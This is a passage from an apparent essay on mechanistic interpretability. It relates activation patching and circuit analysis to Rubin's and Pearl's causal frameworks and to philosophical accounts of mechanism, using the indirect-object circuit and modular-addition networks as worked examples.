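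Tests on artificial models can understate the problem. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found practically no interactions in 99 of them. The compiler gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, so components seldom affect one another except where the program requires it. A method that works well on these models may fail on a trained one.

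### What noising and denoising hide

The indirect-object circuit shows which heads each method misses. The effects are on the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair has three different names. "Head 9.6" is head 6 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect (denoising) | Interaction | Natural indirect effect (noising) |
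|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

Noising makes the name movers look unimportant. Head 9.9 has the largest pure indirect effect of all 144 heads but ranks only 12th under noising. Head 9.6 falls from 2nd to 142nd because removing it improves the model's preference for "Mary". This may be because the negative name movers partly cancel what the name movers write, so removing a name mover gives them less to cancel.

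Denoising misses a different group, the nine heads that detect the repeated name and pass that information on. Their pure indirect effects are close to zero, and only one of them ranks among the top 26. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name for this mechanism to work on. It also lacks both "Mary" and "John" in most cases. In those cases, restoring an induction head can provide the signal for which name to avoid, but the name movers have neither relevant name to copy.

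Vaidvanathan and colleagues use negative interactions to explain why simple searches overlook backup heads. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4 and 12 under denoising but between 15 and 128 under noising. The explanation is only partly successful, since three of the four still rank in the top 26 under noising and a search for a 26-head circuit would find them. The size of the interaction also doesn't identify the true backups. Head 10.2, which takes over when the name movers are gone, has a smaller interaction than heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which don't take over. A head's interaction with the rest of the network as a whole doesn't show which particular heads it interacts with.

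To find that out, researchers have to patch several heads at once. The effect of removing two components is the sum of their separate effects plus a cross-interaction. In the year task, removing one early feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small lowers the model's score by 0.374, and removing the next one lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, because each layer can partly make up for the other. Larger groups have a possible cross-interaction for every pair, every triple and so on, which comes to more than 67 million for a circuit of 26 heads.

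These terms explain why removing all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by only 3.68, when removing just the circuit's 26 heads lowers it by 4.75. Removing the other 118 heads from an intact model lowers it by 1.44, so if the two effects were additive, removing all the heads would lower it by 6.19. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the rest is therefore about −2.5. Once the circuit is gone, removing the other heads *raises* the logit difference by 1.08, so the same 118 heads help the model choose "Mary" when the circuit is present and push it towards "John" when the circuit is absent. Removing all the heads did less damage than removing only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result isn't an artefact of averaging.

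There is therefore no single answer to how much of the behaviour this circuit accounts for. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest treating interactions as information about how components work together, rather than as an error to remove. That seems right, but on this view a patching score describes a component in a particular setting, and we can't add up such scores to learn what a group of components will do.

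### Potential outcomes from equations

All the effects so far come from a table of runs. Someone who follows Rubin could fill in the table without saying how any head computes its output. Pearl's approach instead starts with a structural causal model.

A structural causal model has two kinds of variable. Exogenous variables, such as the prompt, get their values from outside the model. Each endogenous variable, such as a head's output, has one equation that gives its value as a function of other variables. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant and solve the remaining equations. The two-head model of preemption, with A = x and a backup B that responds to A, was a small structural causal model.

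We can compute every potential outcome from such a model. Pearl (2014), in *On the First Law of Causal Inference*, argues that this procedure gives potential outcomes their meaning, and compares them to derivatives. One could teach the rules for derivatives without mentioning the slope of a curve, but students would not know where the rules came from.

The economist Guido Imbens, who has written a textbook with Rubin, replied that writing down the right equations is the hard part. He prefers to start from potential outcomes, which he finds easier and less prone to error. In one of his examples, a firm knows how much it would produce with each possible amount of labour, and chooses the amount of labour that maximises its profit. That choice depends on the whole list of potential outcomes, so Imbens thinks it more natural to begin with the list. Pearl answered that the list is a structural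 equation, since it gives output as a function of labour.

Imbens's worry applies to any simplified model of a neural network, but not to the raw activations, because the code contains all their equations. A researcher who claims that S-inhibition heads pass the position of the repeated name to name movers has to specify the variables and how each depends on the others, since the code doesn't determine these choices.

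### Tables that no equations can produce

In *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, Ibeling and Icard (2023) ask when a table of potential outcomes could have come from a structural causal model, and find that two principles are crucial.

- *Composition.* If a variable would have a certain value anyway, then setting it to that value changes nothing else.
- *Reversibility.* If setting Z to z makes Y equal y, and setting Y to y makes Z equal z, then Y equals y without either intervention.

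Composition and reversibility both hold in structural models whose equations always have exactly one solution. Composition holds because replacing an equation with the constant it was already producing doesn't change the solution. Reversibility holds because the values y and z together satisfy both equations, so they must belong to the only solution. In a transformer, information flows only forwards, so one of the two variables can't affect the other, and reversibility follows from composition. Composition is therefore the principle that matters for circuit research.

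Ibeling and Icard prove that a table has a structural representation if and only if we can fill in all its missing entries without violating either principle. It isn't enough that the existing entries contain no violation. Suppose heads A and B can each be 0 or 1, and an experimenter reports three results:

1. With A set to 1 and B set to 0, the output is 0.
2. With A set to 1 and B set to 1, the output is 0.
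3. With A set to 1 and B left alone, the output is 1.

No equations for A, B and the output can produce this table. B must be either 0 or 1 when the experimenter leaves it alone, so by composition the third result should match one of the other two, but it matches neither. No two entries contradict each other directly, because the table doesn't show which value B takes when left alone.

An experimenter could still get such results. B outputs a detailed vector when she leaves it alone, but when she "sets B to 1", she may insert an average that later components handle differently. In that case, the variable B leaves out information that affects those components.

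Composition can also be violated when a variable is a sum. Suppose two heads write h1 and h2 to the residual stream, a researcher records only their sum, S = h1 + h2, and a later component uses only the first head's output, so y = h1. In an ordinary run, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, which gives S = 1 and y = 1. The researcher then sets S to 1 by turning off the first head and turning on the second, so that h1 = 0 and h2 = 1. S is still 1, but y is now 0. Under composition, setting S to the value it already had should leave y at 1, so no structural model with only S and y as variables can reproduce both results.

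The problem disappears if we record h1 and h2 separately, since y = h1 holds in every run. Ibeling and Icard prove more generally that every table of potential outcomes is an abstraction of a table that has a structural representation, meaning that the original variables are coarser versions of the variables in that second table. A violation of composition is therefore a sign that a variable has merged states with different effects.

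Such an abstraction can't include every experiment. If the researcher also sets S to 1 by way of the first head, y is 1, and "setting S to 1" now has two different outcomes. A table can list only one of them, so it can't include both experiments. This is the problem of hidden versions of a treatment, and Ibeling and Icard require a good abstraction to be free of it.

The theorem is less helpful to someone who wants to discover a mechanism. It guarantees that some finer system with ordinary equations exists, but doesn't identify it. For a neural network, we already knew that one exists, since the network itself is such a system. Aliprantis (2015), in *A Distinction between Causal Effects in Structural and Rubin Causal Models*, makes a related point about going from a table to equations. More than one structural model can generate the same potential outcomes, because an outcome defined only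 by its treatment is compatible with any number of unobserved steps between the two. For example, a patch that lowers a logit by 0.5 could act through one later head or ten.

### A structural assumption in Rubin's own framework

Researchers who use potential outcomes sometimes rely on composition without saying so. A well-known example is Joshua Angrist, Imbens and Rubin's method for trials in which some patients don't take the treatment they are assigned. The method estimates the treatment's average effect on patients who follow their assignment. It divides the effect of assignment on the outcome by the effect of assignment on whether patients take the treatment.

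The usual justification makes two main assumptions besides random assignment: nobody does the opposite of what they are told, and, once we fix whether a patient takes the treatment, her assignment makes no difference to her outcome. Ibeling and Icard show that these aren't enough by constructing a family of tables that satisfy both assumptions and agree on everything an experiment could measure. In every table the ratio is 1/2, but the true effect is 1/2 + ε, where ε varies from table to table.

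The standard result needs a guarantee that fixing a patient's assignment at the value it would have had anyway is the same as leaving it alone. Composition provides this guarantee, so the result follows in any system that has a structural representation. Needing composition doesn't make the original result wrong, since few people would doubt composition in an ordinary trial, but it does count against the idea that Rubin's framework gets its conclusions from outcomes alone. Some of the framework's best-known conclusions depend on a modest structural assumption about how different potential outcomes are related.

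### Are the two frameworks equivalent?

Pearl has long said that his framework and Rubin's are equivalent, so that a theorem in one is a theorem in the other. In *Causal effects and counterfactual conditionals*, the psychologist Keith Markus (2021) accepts this only in the weak sense that Pearl can use Rubin's notation to express his own theory. That doesn't show that the notation means the same thing in Rubin's theory. Markus adds in the article's supplement that even two theories with the same formal structure could differ in content, because their symbols could mean different things.

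The philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2022), in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, replies that Markus compares the wrong things. Markus shows that a model in one framework differs from its counterpart in the other. Weinberger thinks we should ask whether, for every situation that one framework can describe, the other has a model that can describe it too.

- *Unmeasured common causes.* A structural model that leaves out a link between two error terms says that they have no common cause, while the corresponding Rubin model can leave the question open. Weinberger answers that another structural model can include the link. He admits that the link could mean either that a common cause exists or that the researcher isn't sure, so Rubin's framework is better at expressing uncertainty.
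- *False models.* Someone who adopts a false structural model has to accept the false counterfactuals it implies, but Rubin's notation refers to what would happen to a person without mentioning any model. Weinberger answers that a correct structural model of the person is also available.
- *Variables that are always equal.* As Markus reads him, Rubin allows two variables to be equal by necessity, while Pearl's equation X = Z lets us change one without the other. Weinberger answers that the two variables may be one quantity under two names, or may stand in a relation that isn't causal and that neither framework has to explain.

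An older dispute about job-training programmes shows why this matters. Suppose that people who join voluntarily become more employable, but people who are forced to join become resentful and gain nothing. Forcing someone to join who would have joined anyway then changes her result, even though her value is "joined" in both cases. This violates the simplest case of composition, which statisticians call consistency. Pearl would reject any model in which the programme helps people who are forced to join. Some of Rubin's followers would prefer to study the voluntary programme without taking a position on a compulsory one, and to check consistency case by case.

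Weinberger regards this as a practical disagreement about how much a model should assume, and Ibeling and Icard's theorem supports him. If we replace "joined" with "joined voluntarily" and "joined by force", the equations work again. Any situation that a table can describe therefore has a structural description, as long as we can choose finer variables.

Markus still has a point because of that proviso. A researcher reports a particular model with particular variables, and it doesn't help her readers that a different one would have been correct. A table of effects commits her to less, which can be an advantage when she doesn't know the right variables. So Weinberger seems right about the frameworks as a whole, but it doesn't follow that we can replace a table of effects with a circuit diagram without changing the claim.

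De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, gives an example of how such a replacement can go wrong, which also concerns gender. Let T be 1 for men and 0 for women, X a job applicant's work experience, and Y the score an employer gives her. Suppose that

X = αT + U_X and Y = X + βT + U_Y,

where U_X stands for merit or effort and U_Y for other influences on the score. One analyst uses these equations to ask how the score would change if an applicant's gender changed. Her experience would change too, so the answer is α + β. Another analyst posits potential outcomes and assumes that men and women with the same experience are comparable. He holds experience fixed, so his answer is β. With α = 2 and β = 1, the first analyst finds three times as much bias as the second, from the same data.

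Most of Rubin's followers would advise against adjusting for experience here, because the supposed treatment affects it, so the example doesn't show that the two frameworks conflict. But "what the score would have been if T had been 1" is ambiguous until we say whether the variables between T and the score may change in response. Patches are ambiguous in the same way, so a report of "the effect of the head" is incomplete unless it says whether the components between the head and the output may respond to the patch.

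### Which claims need structure

To show that replacing a head's output with its value from the "he" prompt lowers the score by 0.5, a researcher only needs to run the network twice. She can measure an interaction with four runs, and the result is correct whatever the rest of the network is doing. The same is true of a claim about a single output, as long as she says which components were free to respond. None of these claims requires her to know what the head computes.

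To predict the result of a patch that nobody has tried, a researcher needs equations that describe how the components combine. Single-head scores don't determine what happens when we remove several heads at once, as the case of the 118 heads outside the indirect-object circuit shows. The assumption that the effects add up is already a claim about structure, and it is false in this case. Testing more combinations would help, but with 26 heads there are too many to test them all.

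Claims about what a component represents need at least composition. To say that the network has registered that the subject is singular is to group many different activations into one state. If that state is a cause of the verb, the verb should be the same whichever of those activations produces the state. A researcher can check this by producing the supposed state in several ways and comparing the outputs, which takes more than a single patch but doesn't require a complete structural model. If the outputs differ, as with S = h1 + h2, she should look for a distinction that her description has left out.

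A researcher who claims that a circuit is a mechanism, or that it carries out an algorithm, must also describe how each step depends on the ones before it. The three-step account of the indirect-object task (find the names, discard any that repeat, output the one that remains) is a structural causal model in words. It predicts the effects of intervening on each step, which a list of important heads does not. The account could still be wrong even if it predicted every output correctly, because another set of steps might predict the same outputs, so she would have to test it by intervening on the steps themselves.

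The equation for a head also leaves out how the head computes its output. It gives the output for every possible input, but a lookup table with the same inputs and outputs would satisfy it equally well. To explain the computation, we would have to describe the head's parts. Pearl's framework allows this, since we can always replace one equation with several finer ones, but doesn't require it.

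## Modular addition and mechanistic theories

Mechanists think an equation for a head's output is an incomplete explanation. In their view, we understand why something happens when we know which parts are involved, what each does and how they are organised. Most networks are too large to explain fully in this way. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, came much closer with a one-layer transformer that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They claimed to have fully reverse-engineered its algorithm, but later researchers dispute some of the steps.

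### Three views that go by the name "mechanistic"

For the philosophers Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, causation is a physical process. In Salmon's 1984 version, a process is causal if it can carry a mark. If you scratch a baseball in flight, the scratch is still there when someone catches it, but a shadow that bends as it crosses a bump in the wall straightens out afterwards. Dowe replaced marks with conserved quantities such as energy and charge, and Salmon later adopted a similar view.

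A patch is a little like one of Salmon's marks, since the experimenter alters the residual stream at one layer and finds the alteration further on. But the stream isn't an object moving through space, so a process theory would instead describe the charge moving through a computer chip. It would give a different causal account for each kind of chip that can run the network, and none would need to mention attention heads. The theory may be true of the machine, but it doesn't help anyone decide which components of the network matter.

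Stuart Glennan instead holds that one event causes another when a mechanism connects them. In 1996, he defined a mechanism as a complex system whose parts produce a behaviour by interacting according to direct causal laws. Those interactions usually have mechanisms of their own, but the interactions in fundamental physics do not, so Glennan needs a different account of causation there.

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver were more concerned with explanation than with defining causation. Their 2000 paper describes mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from set-up conditions to a final state. An explanation can stop at whatever parts and activities a field treats as unproblematic, so a biological explanation doesn't have to include particle physics.

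Both of these accounts can apply to a computation if the units of a program count as parts. Rabiza assumes that they do in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). He treats neurons as mathematical abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the hardware, and admits that the question deserves more discussion. The assumption seems reasonable to me as long as we don't identify a neuron with a particular piece of silicon. Its value may be stored in a different memory location on each run, but its inputs, outputs and effects stay the same.

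### How the network adds 100 and 20

Adding hours on a clock is modular addition. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7.

The network has four attention heads and one feed-forward layer of 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs, but it took around 10,000 passes through the data to start answering nearly all the others correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. On their account, the trained network works as follows.

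1. *Turn each number into an angle.* The number n becomes the angle 2πkn/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. The frequency k is how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. With k = 14, the number 100 lands at 140.2° and 20 lands at 172.0°.
2. *Add the angles.* The network uses two trigonometric identities, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. Here the cosine is (−0.768)(−0.990) − (0.640)(0.139), or about 0.67, and the sine is about −0.74. These are the cosine and sine of 312.2°.
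3. *Compare the result with every possible answer.* If an answer lies at angle z, its score is cos(x + y − z), which is highest when the angles match. The number 7 also lies at 312.2°, so it scores 1.
4. *Add up the scores from several frequencies.* At k = 14, the wrong answers 15 and 112 both score 0.998, almost as much as 7. The network therefore also uses k = 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 7 would score 5 in total, while 15 and 112 would each score only about 1.4.

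### Weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first looked for these frequencies in the weights. The embedding matrix, which turns the input numbers into vectors, has sizeable components at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of these. The matrix that maps neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Subtracting these patterns leaves a remainder with less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

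They then checked the activations. Each of the ten patterns corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activations, and along each direction the cosine or sine of the summed angle explained more than 93% of the variance. Most single neurons also fitted the account. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

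Finally, they ablated parts of the computation and measured the loss, which falls as the network gives the right answer more probability. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. Keeping only those ten directions halved the original loss. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

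The ablations make it unlikely that the regular pattern in the weights does nothing, or that the activations correlate with the sum without affecting the answer. Together, the weights, activations and ablations are very good evidence that the network represents the sum as an angle at each of five frequencies and computes the answer from those angles.

There is less evidence for how the network gets from two angles to their sum. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier work described the feed-forward layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Machamer, Darden and Craver would call this account a mechanism sketch, because "the layer adds the angles" names a task without describing the activities that perform it.

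### Parts, activities and organisation

With that gap marked, the account fits the mechanists' scheme well.

| Stage | Parts | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Embedding matrix | Places each number on several circles |
| Middle | Attention heads, and neurons grouped by frequency | Combine two angles into the angle of their sum (details missing) |
| Finish | Output matrix | Scores every answer on each circle and adds the scores |

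The organisation matters as much as the parts. The groups of neurons work in parallel at different frequencies, and 7 is the only answer that every group scores highly. If all of them used k = 14, each would work just as well, but the network would give 7 and 15 nearly the same score.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms, by breaking a capacity down into sub-tasks (decomposition), assigning each sub-task to a part (localisation) and testing the result by experiment. The parts often won't be the neurons and layers that programmers defined, because training creates its own organisation. In the addition network, a researcher finds the right groups of neurons only if she thinks to sort them by frequency.

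A researcher can also group neurons incorrectly by using the wrong Fourier transform. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies networks that multiply modulo a prime number. Earlier researchers had applied the Fourier transform suited to addition and found every frequency in use, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. With the transform suited to multiplication, the neurons fall into clean groups, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition by taking discrete logarithms.

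Kästner and Crook want to know a system's organisation mainly to predict what it will do in new situations. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and anyone who knows about these neurons can predict the mistake.

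### Craver's test for working parts

Not everything inside a system contributes to what the system does. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a test for constitutive relevance, the relation between a mechanism's working parts and the behaviour of the whole. The test combines two kinds of experiment.

- *Bottom-up.* Change what the part does, by inhibiting or stimulating it, and see whether the behaviour of the whole changes.
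- *Top-down.* Change what the whole does, and see whether the part's activity changes.

A part is relevant if it passes both halves of the test and irrelevant if it passes neither. Craver also excludes some parts that pass only the top-down half. For example, blood flow in the brain increases when people perform a mental task, but preventing the increase doesn't stop them from performing it.

The ten directions in the addition network pass both halves of the test, because their activity changes when the network adds different numbers and removing them destroys the network's performance. The sixth frequency in the embedding looks more like blood flow. It varies with the input, but later parts of the network hardly use it, and removing any frequency outside the main five from the logits did not hurt performance.

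Bottom-up experiments can inhibit a mechanism, as ablation does, or stimulate it. To stimulate this one, a researcher could give the network 100 and 20 but set the ten directions to the values they take when the sum is 50. If the account is right, the network should answer 50. This test is harder to pass than ablation because almost any damage can raise the loss, while only a correct account of the directions would predict this answer.

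### Can anyone intervene on the whole?

Craver wanted the experiments in his test to be interventions in Woodward's sense, which affect the outcome only through the variable they change. Critics replied that no top-down experiment can meet this standard, because the behaviour of the whole can't change unless some of its parts change too. Craver held that the behaviour is distinct from the parts' activities and not causally related to them. If so, whatever changes the behaviour must also reach the parts by a route that doesn't pass through the behaviour, which Woodward's definition forbids. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, say that this makes Craver's test either absurd or empty, depending on how its logical form is read.

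The No De-Coupling theory treats the difficulty of changing a whole separately from its parts as evidence. It holds that if no experiment can change the whole without also changing some of its parts, the best explanation is that those parts make up the whole.

Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich gave a different answer in 2021. They redescribed a phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, so that a top-down experiment only has to supply the input. A component is relevant if it lies causally between the two. They listed results that together are enough to establish this:

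1. When we supply the input but block the component, the output changes or disappears.
2. When we stimulate the component, the output appears.
3. When we supply the input and the output appears, the component is active.
4. The component's activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and within an overlapping range.

Circuit researchers already run all three experiments when they ablate a component, patch in a value from another run, and record activations on ordinary inputs. They often neglect the fourth requirement, which excludes evidence from patches that push a component far outside its usual range. Such patches are part of what worried Grant and colleagues about unnatural states. The requirement still allows patches that combine ordinary values of several components in a way no input would.

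Baumgartner and Casini object that this new theory abandons Craver's original aim, because it turns constitution into a kind of causation and gives no way to show that a component is irrelevant. Craver, Glennan and Povich accept that their conditions aren't necessary. Removing one kidney, for instance, has no effect on the body's water balance because the other compensates, yet both kidneys belong to the mechanism. Backup heads compensate in the same way. But if a component can fail the test and still belong to the mechanism, a researcher can't use the test to exclude blood flow either.

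The conditions may not even be sufficient. Baumgartner and Casini describe a case where a component responds to the input only in one context and affects the output only in others. Suppose a head responds to a plural subject only in questions, and the verb depends on the head only in statements. A researcher who mixes the two kinds of sentence could get every result on the list, even though the head never carries information from subject to verb. Baumgartner and Casini recommend keeping the context fixed, blocking the other routes from input to output, and checking whether the input still affects the output. Path patching on a single prompt comes close to this test.

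I think the objection that constitution has become causation matters little for neural networks, because someone who wants to know which components carry a computation from input to output can be content with causal betweenness. Parts that never vary are a harder problem. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle in place, and the bicycle won't move properly without it, but pedalling has no effect on the bracket. Craver, Glennan and Povich count the bracket as part of the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini reply that it isn't causally between pedalling and moving, and that if such standing conditions count, so do gravity and the weather.

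Networks also have parts that act like brackets. One is the constant that a neuron adds to its input whatever the prompt. Another is the connection carrying only word positions, which Miller and colleagues found to belong to a circuit under one ablation but not under another. Because we have a complete list of the network's parts, we can count its constants as part of the mechanism and exclude outside conditions, such as the weather or the temperature of the chip. But this brings back the idea of a whole with definite parts, which the 2021 theory had dropped.

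### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found what they took to be two algorithms. One was the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which they named the clock. In the other, the pizza, the network doesn't add the two angles. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. With w = 2πk/59, that point is

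cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor gives a direction that depends only on the sum a + b. The first factor depends on the difference a − b and can shorten the vector or reverse it. Pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network has to identify the line nearest to a given midpoint, which is like finding the right slice of a pizza.

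The clock needs to multiply sines and cosines together, which attention can do. The pizza only needs absolute values, which come easily to neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. But the pizza has a weakness. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The two algorithms therefore predict different logits for an answer c:

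- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one that had constant attention weights. Both learned the task perfectly. The logit of the right answer depended heavily on a − b in the constant-attention network, but mostly on other things in the standard one. When they restricted the constant-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention, which switched sharply from pizza to clock as attention increased. Many networks fitted neither description, and only 34% of the one-layer networks that mastered the task placed the numbers on circles.

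If this is right, perfect performance on every possible input doesn't show which mechanism a network uses. Craver distinguishes explanations of how a mechanism could work from those of how it actually works. The clock is a possible explanation of any network that adds correctly. To show that a given network actually uses it, researchers need evidence about the steps between input and output.

Rebuilding a mechanism isn't enough either. Rabiza describes how Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI worked out how an image classifier detects curves, then implemented the algorithm from scratch in a new network. A successful reconstruction proves that the algorithm can do the job, but only comparing it with the original network's parts can show that the original uses it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this part of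 their definition of the field. They require explanations to be causal-mechanistic, falsifiable and "ontic", meaning that they refer to things that really exist in the network.

### One algorithm or two?

Later work has made the contrast between clock and pizza less clear. Yip and colleagues explained how the feed-forward layer of a pizza network does its job. Each neuron has a phase, an angle at which it responds most strongly, and its effect on the logits has almost exactly twice that phase. Because the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons' contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles. The exact area is

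∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, this is the score the network needs.

Yip and colleagues also explained why the logits of pizza networks look more like the clock formula than expected. These networks use extra frequencies that are twice the main ones and help with pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the circles for these extra frequencies but thought they played no significant role in the final predictions. If Yip and colleagues are right, the logits of a whole network are a poor guide to which algorithm produced them.

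McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of near neighbours on its circle, as k = 14 did with 7, 15 and 112. Only the right answer is in every set. McCracken and colleagues compare the abstract algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures.

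In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, largely the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that the clock doesn't occur naturally. They examined the neurons' inputs at a single frequency in one clock network and one pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. The pairs of numbers would lie on a circle if attention had already added the angles, but fill a disc if it had only averaged the points. Both networks showed a disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance. The same pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks, and those with learned and fixed attention were almost indistinguishable.

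This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns what the networks' parts do, not just their outputs. But the networks that Zhong and colleagues compared still differed in how much their logits depended on a − b. Nanda and colleagues had also found two heads in their network whose outputs contain products of sines and cosines, as the clock requires. The two kinds of network are probably more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought, but a group without a stake in the result should check whether they are the same.

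Whether these networks share one mechanism also depends on how finely we describe their activities. They may all have one mechanism if we describe the activity as "narrow down the candidates on several circles and keep the one they share", but two if we distinguish "multiply" from "take absolute values". Much of what Nanda and colleagues found holds either way, since both algorithms end with the angle of the sum, but the step that their account left as a black box remains uncertain.

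### Do mechanists ask for more than Woodward?

Woodward set out his own account of mechanisms in 2002. A model describes a mechanism if it meets four conditions.

1. It describes an organised set of parts.
2. A generalisation that is invariant under interventions describes how each part behaves.
3. We can change the generalisation for one part without changing those for the others. This is modularity.
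4. We can use all this to work out how the overall output would change if we altered a part or its input.

The addition network largely satisfies modularity. Each group of neurons affects the logits only at its own frequency, so removing one group doesn't change the others' contributions. This is partly because Nanda and colleagues built the network without the rescaling step that causes some of the self-repair in language models.

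Backup heads satisfy modularity. They behave differently when another head is removed because their inputs change, but the rule that takes them from input to output stays the same. Facts stored in a single feed-forward matrix are more of a problem. Editing one fact can disturb others, so "the Space Needle fact" is a worse candidate for a part than the whole matrix. Because a programmer can overwrite any line of code, modularity is easy to satisfy at that level and becomes a real test only when researchers propose larger or more abstract parts.

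Mechanists ask for more detail than Woodward does. He could accept the feed-forward layer as one part with a reliable rule, while a mechanist would want to know how the layer's own parts produce that rule. Yip and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether someone has explained this. With 59 numbers there are 3,481 possible pairs, and anyone can describe the layer's behavior by running it on all of them. They don't count this as understanding how the layer works. Their own account lets them bound the layer's error without trying every pair, using an amount of computation that grows with the number of weights. Mechanists also have to stop somewhere, but a network gives them a natural place to do so, at the additions and multiplications in each neuron, which need no further explanation.

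Many mechanists also believe that activities *produce* their effects, and that production is more than a pattern of dependence. Craver, Glennan and Povich prefer this view, even though every experiment on their list tests only whether one thing makes a difference to another. It is hard to see what production would add in a neural network once we know each arithmetic step and that the computer carried it out. The mechanists' demand for detail matters more in practice. A diagram whose nodes are whole attention heads can meet all of Woodward's conditions, but a mechanist will call it a sketch until someone explains how the heads perform the functions they are labeled with.

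## Alignment maps and causal abstraction

A network that adds three numbers could start with the first two or the last two and give the same answers. To find out which it does, researchers write a procedure as a causal model and guess which part of the network corresponds to each step. They then change a step in the model, make the matching change in the network, and compare the outputs. This is the main test of whether a network runs a particular algorithm. How much matching outputs prove depends on how freely researchers can choose the correspondence between steps and parts.

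### Making the same change twice

Suppose the proposed algorithm takes X, Y and Z, computes S = X + Y, and outputs S + Z. A researcher suspects that a certain group of neurons holds S. She picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 9).

1. On the source, S is 9. She runs the algorithm on the base but sets S to 9, so it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
2. She runs the network on the source and saves the group's activations.
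3. She runs the network on the base with those activations patched in.
4. She checks whether the network also outputs 12.

An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it would have on another input. In the network, this is ordinary activation patching. If the group held Y + Z instead, the patch would set its value to 14, and the network would add X = 1 and output 15. If the network did not use the group, the output would stay at 6.

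A single match could be a coincidence. For example, with (4, 5, 6) as the source, the network would output 12 whether the group held X + Y or Y + Z. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the network and the algorithm give the same output after matching changes.

Even a wrong hypothesis gets some matches. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, a group that has no effect on the output will score 6.7%, because the base and the source have the same X + Y that often by chance. A group that holds only X will score 10%. When the answer is yes or no, guessing may score about 50%.

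The test is stricter than an ordinary patching score because the algorithm predicts a specific output for each pair. It also checks composition. The pairs (4, 5) and (1, 8) both make S equal to 9, so patches from either should have the same effect.

### The theory behind the test

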